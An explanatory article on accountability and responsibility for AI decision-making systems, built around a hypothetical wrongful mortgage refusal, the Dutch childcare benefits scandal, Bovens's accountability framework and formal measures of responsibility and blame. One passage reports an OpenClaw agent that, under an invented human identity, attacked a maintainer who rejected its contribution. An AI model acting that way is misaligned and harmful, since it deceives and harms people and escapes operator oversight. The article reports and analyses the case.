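# Accountability, explanation and the chain of responsible people behind AI decision-making systems

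## What AI decision-making systems do and who stands behind them

An AI decision-making system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people or actions, usually by rules learned from data. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to rank job applicants, and public agencies to pick out benefit claims for investigation. Other systems, called AI agents, carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip. Researchers and lawmakers who work on accountability want to know who has to explain a decision, defend it, and correct it if it was wrong. This is often unclear because the decision usually results from the work of several people and organisations.

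Machines have made decisions for a long time. A station gate checks a ticket and opens or stays shut, and a search engine picks which of trillions of pages to list first. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, gives these examples in the World Federation of Exchanges' *AI does not happen to us*. She thinks AI decisions differ because they are more complex, have more impact, rest on algorithms that people may find impossible to understand, and often go ahead without anyone stepping in. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were using AI in some form, and listed scoring borrowers among the uses.

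### A refused mortgage

In a hypothetical case, someone with an income of €32,000 applies to a bank for a mortgage. A data supplier's record lists debts of €14,000 for the applicant. The bank runs the application through a model it bought from a vendor, and the model estimates the risk of default (the chance that the borrower will fail to repay) at 11.5%. The bank refuses applications with a risk above 10%, and a loan officer approves this refusal without checking the file. But €10,000 of the recorded debt belongs to someone else. With the true debt of €4,000, the model would have estimated the risk at 8.0%, below the bank's limit.

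The inputs come first. The model works only from the record, so a false debt counts exactly as much as a real one.

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the decision rule, for instance "refuse if debts exceed half of income". Dignum (2019) explains in her book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that nobody writes such a rule in machine learning, and that the system acts on patterns it has found in earlier cases. For a credit model, the developer typically supplies records of many past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and a program adjusts a set of numerical weights until the predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Logistic regression, a simple and long-used version, multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If the vendor's model had this form, we could work out the effect of debt from the two figures in the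 example. A risk of 8.0% means odds of 8 to 92, and 11.5% means odds of 11.5 to 88.5, so an extra €10,000 of debt multiplies the odds of default by about 1.5. Many newer models combine far more weights in ways that cannot be interpreted this easily.

The model outputs a score, which is easy to misread. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its percentages match actual default rates, about 115 of every 1,000 borrowers with records like this one would default and 885 would repay. So even if the false record had been accurate, the applicant would most likely have repaid the loan.

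The bank chose the threshold that turns the score into a refusal; it did not come from the data. With a limit of 12%, the same applicant would have stayed under it, even with the wrong record. The international standard quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also separates predictions from decisions. It describes an AI system as containing a model that produces predictions, which the system, people, or both then turn into recommendations, decisions and actions. Here the last step was the loan officer's approval.

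Dignum compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie. A recipe can't bake a pie by itself, and the pie depends as much on the apples and the baker as on the recipe. In the mortgage case, the algorithm may have been sound, but one of its inputs was bad, and nobody checked the result before it went out.

The people and organisations in the example fill roles that recur wherever such systems are in use.

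| In the example | General term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Data supplier | Whoever provides the records that a system works from |
| Vendor | Developer | Whoever builds a system or model; EU law calls the one who puts it on the market the provider |
| Bank | Deployer | The organisation that puts a system to use in its own work |
| Loan officer | Operator | The person who runs or supervises a system while it works |
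| Applicant | Affected person | The person a decision is about, who often never touches the system |

A user is a person who gives a system its task or relies on its output. The loan officer is both a user and the operator, but the two roles can belong to different people.

The number of these roles that one company holds varies. In its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), the EBA asks banks whether, for each kind of AI use, they used an off-the-shelf product, had an outside firm build one, adapted someone else's, or developed their own. A bank that built its own model would be both developer and deployer.

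### Systems that plan and act

A scoring model takes in a record and outputs a number. An AI agent receives a goal and works towards it in steps, using tools such as web searches, forms or payments and adjusting to what it finds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes agents from older automation, which followed a path fixed by a programmer. A trained model generates an agent's plan as the agent works, which makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict. "Agent" is a technical term here and does not imply that the software is a legal person or has legal authority to act for anyone.

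In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, generally reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents divide up a complex task and work on it over a longer time with little supervision.

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to book flights to a conference. One time the agent books a morning flight that arrives just in time for the first session and a return after the last one. Another time it books the return for the morning of the final day because that ticket is on sale. The user never said that staying to the end mattered. In another example, an agent has to arrange an appointment with someone who turns out to be unavailable, so it books one with a different person who is free.

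Tracing what went wrong works differently in the two kinds of system. In the mortgage case, the bank can replace €14,000 with €4,000, run the model again and see what effect the error had. With an agent, each step depends on the ones before. Dignum and Dignum point out that other agents may already have acted on an unwanted result by the time the user notices, so somebody has to work out which actions to undo. Unlike the mortgage applicant, the traveller also gave the system an instruction, and a careless instruction may be part of the cause. Dignum and Dignum add that few governance frameworks clearly specify who is responsible for what an agent does.

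In the EBA's 2025 figures, 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI in processes that face consumers, most commonly to spot fraud and help staff handle customers' requests. The 2026 questionnaire lists agentic AI among the techniques a bank may report using to assess creditworthiness, so some future credit refusals may not follow the sequence from record to score to threshold.

### When a decision is ethically loaded

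In her 2019 book, Dignum uses three decisions as examples: whether to release a prisoner on parole, what illness a patient has, and whether to refuse a mortgage. These decisions are ethically loaded, meaning that they affect someone's interests or rights and reasonable people may weigh the values at stake differently. By contrast, most people would see little to argue about when a station gate rejects an expired ticket.

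All three decisions are difficult because they can be wrong in two ways, and each harms different people. A parole board that releases too readily puts future victims at risk, and one that releases too rarely keeps people in prison who would have done no harm. A cautious diagnostic system sends healthy patients for treatment they don't need, while a less cautious one misses disease. A bank that refuses loans above a 10% risk of default turns away people just over the limit, nearly nine in ten of whom would have repaid, to avoid a smaller number of losses. The bank may have good reasons for this, but more data on defaults would not show that the trade-off is fair.

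The complaint about the wrong debt is different. Nobody thinks a bank should hold one person's debts against another, so the parties only need to find and correct a mistake, not weigh values. The applicant has both complaints, and answering one does not resolve the other.

In his review of Dignum's book, Neil Yorke-Smith, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, quotes her view that an AI system's consequences are real whether or not it can reason about ethics (Yorke-Smith, 2020). In an interview with Umeå University, Dignum traces the ethical content of these systems to human choices about which data to collect, whose interests to put first, what to optimise and which trade-offs to accept.

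Her book also lists who might be responsible for such a decision: the developer of the algorithm, the providers of the data, the makers of the sensors that gathered it, the legislator who authorised the use, and the user who accepted the machine's result. She says that distributing responsibility correctly among them is not simple.

### Dignum's three principles

Two years before the book, Dignum had proposed three principles for designing AI systems: accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). She introduced them in a conference paper in June 2017 and defined them more fully that September in the journal of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

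*Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, September 2017) defines accountability as "the need to explain and justify one's decisions and actions" to partners, users and others with whom the system interacts. Dignum writes that accountability requires decisions to be derivable from the algorithms that produced them, and that the system must represent in some way the moral values and social norms that apply where it operates. She uses responsibility to mean both "the role of people themselves" and an AI system's own ability to answer for what it decides and to spot errors or surprising outcomes. Responsibility requires ways to link a decision to the fair use of data and to the actions of everyone involved. She defines transparency as the need to "describe, inspect and reproduce" the mechanisms by which a system decides and adapts, and includes how people govern the data.

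In the mortgage case, accountability requires reasons for the refusal. Responsibility requires a trail from the refusal back to the people who contributed to it. Transparency requires a way to inspect the model and find out where the €14,000 came from.

The definition of responsibility, though, says that people are responsible and also that the system should be able to answer for its decisions, and these claims are in tension. The same tension appears in the rest of the article. Dignum calls AI systems fundamentally tools, fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users, but she also writes that no system can be truly intelligent if it cannot understand responsibility. It is hard to see how a tool could answer for anything in the full sense. If the bank referred the applicant to the model, the applicant might at best get a list of the factors behind the score, and the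 false debt would stay on the record until a person removed it.

In the June paper, *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) ties accountability to answerability, blame and liability, and responsibility to being in charge of something or being its cause. She argues that, by these definitions, a learning system that cannot explain its decision is responsible but not accountable, and one can even call the machine the "directly responsible entity". This is much less strange if "responsible" means only "cause", as when people hold a storm responsible for a power cut. Dignum also insists that a clear chain must link the AI system's decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and others who contributed, even where the system is the direct cause.

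On a modest reading of the awkward half of the September definition, people do the answering, and a system could help by keeping a record of its inputs, showing which of them raised the score, and flagging an entry that looks wrong. The mention of identifying errors fits this reading, and so does most of what Dignum wrote later. She repeated the definitions unchanged in Delft Design for Values' *The ART of AI Design* (2018). But in her 2019 book she denied that responsibility can ever lie with an AI system, since it is an artefact that people make for a purpose. Her lecture slides from that year, also titled *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, put a "chain of responsible actors" under the heading of responsibility. By 2022 she was rejecting the other reading outright. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a paper based on a conference keynote, Dignum (2022) wrote that responsible AI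 asks more of people, who must also answer for having chosen to use AI in the first place, and that it is not a way to hand responsibility to machines and relieve people of theirs.

*AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) presents Dignum's principle simply as a chain linking a system's actions to its stakeholders' decisions. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, places the burden of justifying decisions made with AI systems on the people who create and use those systems.

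Some researchers still consider whether software could itself give an account. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) observe that most research treats AI as an object of accountability, something for people to track and constrain. They ask instead what an agent would need in order to give accounts of its conduct and to demand them from other agents, human or artificial. They focus more on how agents produce and use such accounts, for instance to correct a faulty plan, than on who deserves the blame. An agent of this kind could tell the bank a good deal about a failure, but that doesn't settle whether it could answer for the failure in the bank's place.

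The refused applicant needs to know who must answer for the decision: the data supplier that recorded the wrong debt, the vendor, the bank, or the officer who approved the refusal. The bank might reply that the model produced the number, and somebody would then have to explain why the model cannot answer for it. A proper answer might only require explaining how €14,000 of recorded debt became a risk of 11.5%, or the bank might also have to justify setting the cutoff for refusal at 10%.

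## Accountability: owing an account to someone who can judge it

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Research on algorithms now usually starts from this definition. Under it, the bank would not be giving the refused applicant accountability if it ignored a letter asking for reasons, or sent a brief, polite reply that nobody could challenge.

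Bovens kept the definition narrow because the word had come to mean little more than good government. One scholar he cites called public services accountable if they were good, cheap and courteous, but a definition that broad makes it hard to check whether a given organisation is accountable. The original meaning was closer to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's property holders to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents recorded in the Domesday Books. The roles have since reversed, and citizens now call the authorities to account.

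### Three phases and what may follow

Giving an account usually has three phases. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, and if something went wrong, it must also explain and justify itself. In the mortgage case, the bank would disclose the recorded debts, the risk score and its limit. The second phase is debate. The applicant asks where the €14,000 came from, and perhaps why the bank sets the limit at 10%, and the loan officer has to admit to not having checked the file. Finally, the forum judges the conduct, and consequences may follow.

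Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is only providing information. He requires only that they be possible, so a forum that hears a good explanation and takes no further action has still held the actor to account. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to formally punish anyone, and because forums sometimes reward good conduct.

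This wording is so broad that the condition excludes little by itself, because Bovens also counts bad publicity as a consequence and almost every organisation risks that. The other conditions exclude more, especially that the actor has to answer and that it answers to a specific forum.

A forum doesn't need to impose the consequences itself. Audit offices expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, the applicant can question the bank but can't fine it, and would need an ombudsman, a regulator or a court for that.

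Drawing on research on public services, Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that people expect after a failure. Redress means correcting the error, so the bank removes the false debt, runs the model again and reconsiders the loan. Compensation pays for harm, for instance if the applicant has lost the house to another buyer. A sanction punishes whoever was responsible. Guarantees of non-repetition change how the organisation works, for example by making officers confirm debts with applicants before refusing them. One remedy doesn't guarantee the others, so the false debt could stay on the record even after a regulator fined the bank.

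### Explaining without a forum

Dignum's definition of accountability is very close to Bovens's shortest version, "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". Bovens thinks this phrase already implies a forum, and he sets out what the forum may do. Dignum's audience is whoever interacts with the system, and she gives it no right to question, judge or impose anything. Her definition also omits the blame and liability that she had tied to accountability a few months earlier.

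Under that definition, the bank could do its duty with a letter giving the recorded debts, the score and the limit, and adding that defaults are expensive. The letter would contain an explanation and a justification but still rest on somebody else's debt. The mistake would be discovered only if the applicant could reply, and the bank has little reason to take the reply seriously if it faces no consequences. The applicant might not even belong to the audience, having never used the system.

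In Dignum's defence, she was writing principles for design, and a designer can make a system produce reasons but cannot supply a body to judge them. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) separates accountability as a virtue, a quality we praise in officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. Dignum's principle is closer to the virtue, but a person with a complaint needs the mechanism.

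Transparency is no substitute for accountability either. If the bank published the model's weights on its website, anyone could inspect them, but nobody would have to answer questions about them. Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to whom* concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience, one able to understand and challenge what it sees. The political scientist Jonathan Fox argued in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) that neither necessarily produces the other. He pointed out that exposure works through shame, so it has little effect on people who feel none. Accountability is also possible without transparency, since an ombudsman might examine the bank's files in confidence and get the refusal reversed without the public learning anything. Dignum's definition covers at most what Fox called "soft" accountability, where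 an institution only has to answer, and not "hard" accountability, which adds sanctions or remedies.

Liability also differs from accountability. It is a legal duty to compensate or be punished, and it can exist without moral fault. The bank could meet its liability without explaining anything by settling the applicant's claim with a payment and a confidentiality clause. Conversely, a minister may have to explain a failure to parliament and resign over it even if no court could order the minister to pay.

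### Which actor, which forum, what and when

Bovens had public bodies in mind, and an algorithm complicates each part of his definition. Maranke Wieringa, in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020), collected 242 articles from 2008 to 2018 and sorted the 93 most important under his headings. She arrived at what she calls a networked account, in which several actors answer to different forums for their own design, use or decisions throughout the system's life.

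Bovens describes four options for a forum seeking the responsible actor in an organisation: it can address the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member, or each individual for their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest. Addressing the whole organisation is often more practical, because a court can turn to the bank without first working out who did what. Wieringa also distinguishes actors by role, separating those who decide on a system and its specifications, those who develop it and those who use it.

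Systems bought from outside make this harder, since the bank and the vendor can blame each other. Wieringa reports an argument by the business ethicist Kirsten Martin that a firm supplying such a system voluntarily takes part in the decision, and so has a duty to respect the norms of the setting where the system will be used. Wieringa also takes from the literature the useful questions of who answers for harm when the system works correctly and who answers when it doesn't. The applicant's two complaints roughly match these two cases. The 10% limit did what the bank intended, while the wrong debt was a failure that began with the data supplier.

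Sometimes a forum cannot find an actor to hold to account. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and applies them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. The agent was using an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no amount of effort can achieve accountability while such an arrangement stays as it is. People can change the arrangement, for instance by requiring every agent to have a registered operator.

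The forums vary just as much. Bovens lists five kinds, and the mortgage case could involve all of them.

| Kind of forum | Examples from Bovens | In the mortgage case |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Voters, parliaments | A parliamentary committee that questions the finance minister about lending rules |
| Legal | Civil, administrative and criminal courts | A court that hears the applicant's claim |
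| Administrative | Ombudsmen, audit offices, supervisory authorities | The banking supervisor or the data protection authority |
| Professional | Professional associations, disciplinary tribunals | An association of software engineers with a code of conduct |
| Social | Interest groups, charities, clients | The applicant, or a consumer organisation |

Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because each forum wants different information and applies its own criteria. A banking supervisor might welcome a limit stricter than 10%, while a consumer organisation might object that 10% is already too strict.

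Wieringa thinks the actors should account for more than how the system works. They should also explain why the organisation wanted it, which alternatives it rejected, who decided what error rate was acceptable, and why people thought the system was good enough. She wants actors to give this account at every stage. Before development, they would explain the system's purpose and who will be affected; during development, the choice of data and the test results; and afterwards, whether the system still does what they intended. To limit the work this takes, she proposes a modular account, with the most detail where a system affects people most.

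Bovens, however, describes accountability as retrospective and distinguishes it from consultation before a decision. The two views are compatible if the account always concerns a choice already made. A bank that explains its 10% limit to a supervisor before the first customer applies is still answering for a past decision.

Wieringa is wary of forums without power. Companies that set up their own ethics initiatives answer to nobody who can enforce anything, and she warns that such initiatives may be "virtue-washing", a display of good behaviour that helps a company avoid stricter oversight.

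### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, who administer childcare benefits, adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as partly self-learning, with Dutch citizenship among its inputs, so that people without it got higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. Officials could label a parent a fraudster over a missing signature or a late payment and demand large sums back at once. The authorities also had to seize enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which rewarded them for accusing people, rightly or wrongly.

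Tens of thousands of parents and carers faced false accusations of fraud. Amnesty International lists debt, unemployment, evictions and divorces among the results.

Some of the data behind the scores was as unreliable as the false debt in the mortgage case. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the tax authorities kept secret blacklists for two decades. The lists included both credible and unsubstantiated signs of fraud, and being on one raised a family's risk score for childcare benefits.

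The model caused only part of the scandal, and Amnesty International does not claim otherwise. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, a mother who got a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her allowance going back to 2008. Amnesty International dates the authorities' adoption of the model to a year after that letter, so something else must have led to it. An account of the algorithm alone would have left out the rules and recovery policies through which a suspicion ruined people.

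The parents were the first to demand an account. They asked which information was wrong or which evidence was missing, but often got no answer, so the accountability process stalled in the information phase. Even officials who wanted to explain a score could not have done so, because the system did not show them what information had produced it.

A forum can have every power in Bovens's definition and still accept a bad justification. The courts could question and overrule the tax authorities, but for years the administrative judges accepted a strict reading of the law under which parents could lose the entire benefit over a small shortfall. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, abandoned that reading in October 2019.

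Parliament obtained the broadest account. Its investigation committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month but stayed on as a caretaker government. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability, in which those at the top take the blame for everyone below. By his definition, the cabinet had been held to account by parliament. But in October 2021 Amnesty International was still reporting that parents had been denied meaningful information about the model's results in their own cases.

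The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, looked at a narrower matter. In July 2020 it found that parts of the tax authorities' working method between January 2014 and May 2018 had been discriminatory and unlawful, the IT news site Computable reported. The regulator had planned to announce a sanction that autumn but missed its deadline for lack of staff. In November 2021 it fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million in a formal decision, the *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, explains that the minister formally answers for the data processing, and that the tax authorities had kept the dual nationality of 1.4 million people on file until 2018. The regulator later imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, over the blacklist.

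Both fines were sanctions that one part of the state paid to another, and neither compensated any family. None of these consequences fell on whoever had chosen nationality as an input. Criminal law offered little against the organisation either because, as Bovens noted in 2007, the Netherlands accepts criminal liability for local public bodies but not for organs of the state. In January 2021 the cabinet separately announced a fixed amount of compensation for each victim, which Amnesty International criticised for ignoring individual circumstances and offering no redress for the discrimination.

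Guarantees against repetition have taken longest. In August 2025 the regulator asked the tax authorities for a plan to test their selection tools against the EU's data protection rules, including the article on automated decisions, according to a Dutch finance ministry memo, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie* (2025). In March 2026, more than five years after the cabinet fell, the regulator still had the tax authorities under intensified supervision, as its letter *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026) shows.

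## Responsibility: its senses, its conditions and how it divides among several people

A forum judging whoever chose nationality as an input to the Dutch benefits model would need to know what that person did and whether they deserve blame for it. The word "responsible" can refer to either, and it has several other senses, so two people can agree that a bank is responsible for a refusal and mean different things.

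### Hart's ship captain

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses of "responsibility" with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes and examines in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. There were rumours that he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. The courts found him criminally responsible for his negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

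Hart found four senses of responsibility in the story: role, cause, capacity, and legal or moral liability. Cranefield and Oren mention two longer lists, by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Michael Davis, with nine senses each. Five senses are enough for the mortgage case if we count blame and legal liability separately.

| Sense | The captain | The mortgage case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keeping everyone on board safe | The supplier has to keep accurate records, and the officer has to review refusals |
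| Cause | The drinking, and perhaps the storms | The false debt, the bank's limit and the officer's approval |
| Capacity | The doctors thought he was sane | The officer can understand and control what he or she does |
| Blame | He deserves blame for the deaths | Anyone who was careless and has no good excuse |
| Liability | The courts held him to account for the losses | Whoever the law orders to compensate the applicant |

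Hart thought that we call a task a responsibility only if it is fairly complex and needs attention over time. A soldier ordered to pick up one piece of litter has a duty to do it, but the task is not a responsibility in this sense. The loan officer's responsibility is to review refusals properly, which takes more than pressing a button when a refusal appears on the screen.

Hart also noticed that the tense of the verb matters. If someone says that a living person *was* responsible for an outcome, they usually mean that the person caused it, while *is* responsible suggests blame or liability. The data supplier clearly *was* responsible for the refusal, but showing that it is also to blame or liable takes more argument.

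Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, apply Hart's senses to AI systems. They count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the outcome. Every entry in the "cause" row for the mortgage passes this test, including the bank's limit, which may be reasonable. Porter and colleagues stress that causing harm does not by itself make anyone blameworthy. They criticise NHS England guidance that told investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it is associated with blame. They argue that investigators cannot understand how the harm came about without the word. They also warn that people who confuse cause with blame tend to blame the nearest human, here the loan officer.

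### Control, knowledge and having to answer

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for an action: the person had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff illustrates both conditions in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) with a guest who breaks a valuable vase. The guest isn't to blame if a child knocked them off balance, because they had no control. They also aren't to blame if the host had just put the vase behind a door, because they could not have known that opening the door would break it.

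The knowledge has to be about the right thing. In an example from Rudy-Hiller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is on it, and she falls. On a first version of the knowledge condition, which many philosophers dispute, John is to blame only if he knew that pressing the button would make her fall. The loan officer knew that the approval would deny someone a mortgage, but not that the reason would be a stranger's debt.

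The officer seems to have had control, since a call to the applicant would probably have exposed the mistake. An engineer whose manager overruled every warning about bad records would be in the opposite position, with knowledge but little control. The officer was free to make that call, which counts against some philosophers' argument that learning machines deprive everyone involved of both knowledge and control.

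People may have to answer for something without deserving blame for it. In another of Duff's examples, a driver admits to having hit a parked car. The owner can't yet blame the driver but can demand an explanation. The driver might offer a justification, such as swerving to avoid a child, or an excuse, such as a sudden failure of well-maintained steering. In both cases the driver accepts having to answer for the damage. A driver who had been unconscious after an unforeseeable fit would instead deny having done anything. The owner can blame the driver if the explanation is inadequate, for instance if the driver swerved to avoid a snail or never had the steering checked.

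Duff points out that in ordinary morality we have to answer even for accidents that were not our fault, and it is up to us to provide the excuse. In criminal courts, the prosecution must usually prove both the act and a guilty state of mind before the defendant has to answer. British food law is closer to ordinary morality. A shopkeeper who sells unsafe food has to answer for it in court, and can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. By the same reasoning, the bank owes the applicant an answer before anyone has shown that it was at fault.

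### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it among the barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts a standard example, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate, the interface was badly designed, and nobody properly followed up the accident reports. Any one of these failings might not have been fatal without the others. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed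 the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame a single person.

When many hands contribute to a harm, responsibility can be hard to assign for two reasons. Sometimes nobody knows who did what, and better records would help. Even when all the facts are available, as in the mortgage case, it can be unclear how much each contribution matters when the harm also depended on the others.

Companies often try to settle the matter in advance with a RACI matrix, a chart that shows who is responsible for, accountable for, consulted on and informed about each activity. Cranefield and Oren explain that several people may share the work, but only one is accountable and makes the final decision. If the bank named its head of lending, the applicant would know whom to ask. But the head of lending might never have seen the file, so the chart wouldn't show who deserves blame.

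Another option is to hold the group responsible. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* distinguishes two meanings of collective responsibility: each member of a group bears some of it, or the organisation bears it as an agent in its own right. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but think this responsibility comes down to the choices of the people in them. If they are right, the applicant who blames the bank is really blaming people at the bank, and we still have to work out which ones.

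### Measuring a contribution

Bovens thought it fairest to judge individuals by their own contributions, which requires a way to compare those contributions. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed one in their 2004 paper *Responsibility and Blame*, which begins with the example of an election.

If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have. A simple test of causation, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without this one vote, would then make nobody a cause of the victory. Chockler and Halpern avoid this by asking how many other things would have to change before this one vote decided the result. If the smallest such number is *k*, then

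degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1).

In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch, making the count 6–5, before any one voter's vote is decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 for each member of the majority, so each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser did not cause the victory, so their degree is 0.

In the mortgage case, suppose the vendor's software included a check that would have caught the false debt, but one of the vendor's engineers had disabled it. The wrongful refusal then required three failures: the supplier recorded the debt, the engineer disabled the check, and the officer didn't look at the file. Any one of the three could have prevented the refusal by acting differently, so each has a degree of 1.

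These degrees add up to 3 because they are not shares of a fixed total. An official dividing a compensation bill could not take each person's amount directly from them.

Now suppose two suppliers had each reported the false debt, and either report would have been enough to cause the refusal. One supplier's report is decisive only if we suppose the other was never made, so *k* is 1 and each supplier has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The engineer and the officer could each still have prevented the refusal alone, so each keeps a degree of 1.

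If all three safeguards had worked, each would have had a degree of responsibility of only 1/3 for the correct outcome, because the other two would have to fail before it became decisive. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure this way to check how well a system tolerates faults. If a component has a degree of 1, its failure alone would be enough to cause trouble.

The measure gives some odd results when used as a guide to blame. The bank's limit has a degree of 1 because a higher limit would have let the applicant through. The applicant's decision to apply also has a degree of 1, because without an application there would have been no refusal. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternatives, and they concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

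It is also strange that a supplier's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 because another supplier made the same mistake. Chockler and Halpern note that American law on compensation for harm often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility just because there was another.

The result also depends on which changes we treat as possible. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern considers two voters on the winning side who control blocks of votes. Suppose one has 1,000 votes and the other has one. If the larger block can split evenly, the single vote can become decisive after one change, so its owner's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the block has to vote as one, the single vote can never matter, and the degree is 0. Before calculating a degree in the mortgage case, someone would similarly have to decide whether checking the file was a real option for the officer.

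The measure also can't distinguish a voter who decides an election 1–0 from one of the hundred who win it 100–99. Both have a degree of 1, though the second might reasonably feel less responsible. At the time, Halpern was working with Itzhak Gilboa on a version based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a total among participants. In the mortgage case, the Shapley value would give each of the three failures 1/3.

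### Blame and what a person believed

The degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts and leaves out what the person knew, which the degree of blame takes into account. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because as far as any of them knew, he had a one in ten chance of being the killer.

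A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they could expect to have, given what they believed before acting. To calculate it, we multiply their degree of responsibility in each situation they thought possible by its probability, then add up the results.

Suppose the loan officer thought there was a 5% chance that the file contained an error that nobody else would catch and that would lead to a wrongful refusal. The officer would have a degree of responsibility of 1 in that situation and 0 otherwise, so the officer's degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. If the engineer thought it 60% likely that disabling the check would let such an error through, the engineer's degree of blame is 0.6. Both have the same degree of responsibility for the refusal, but the engineer took a much bigger risk with other people's applications.

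One objection is that this rewards ignorance. An officer who never imagined that a record could be wrong would have a degree of blame of 0, lower than that of a colleague who worried about errors. Officers would also have a reason to claim that they had suspected nothing, and a forum can't directly observe what they suspected.

Chockler and Halpern reply that we can judge blame by the beliefs someone should have had. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. By the doctor's own beliefs, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. But if the medical literature documents the danger well, the doctor should have known of it and measured the patient's blood pressure. By that standard, the degree of blame is high. Similarly, if the bank had told its officers that one refusal in four rested on an error that only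 they could catch, the officer's degree of blame would be 0.25, whatever the officer believed. A forum can also check such a figure more easily than a private belief.

Judging the officer by what people learn afterwards would assign too much blame. Everyone knows about the false debt once the applicant has complained, so the officer's degree of blame would be 1.

Most of us accept that a person can be to blame for not finding something out. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me?*, discusses Hart's example of someone who protests "I just didn't think" and is told "But you should have thought". Rudy-Hiller, writing as Fernando Rudy in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, states the general rule that ignorance usually excuses a person unless they are to blame for their ignorance.

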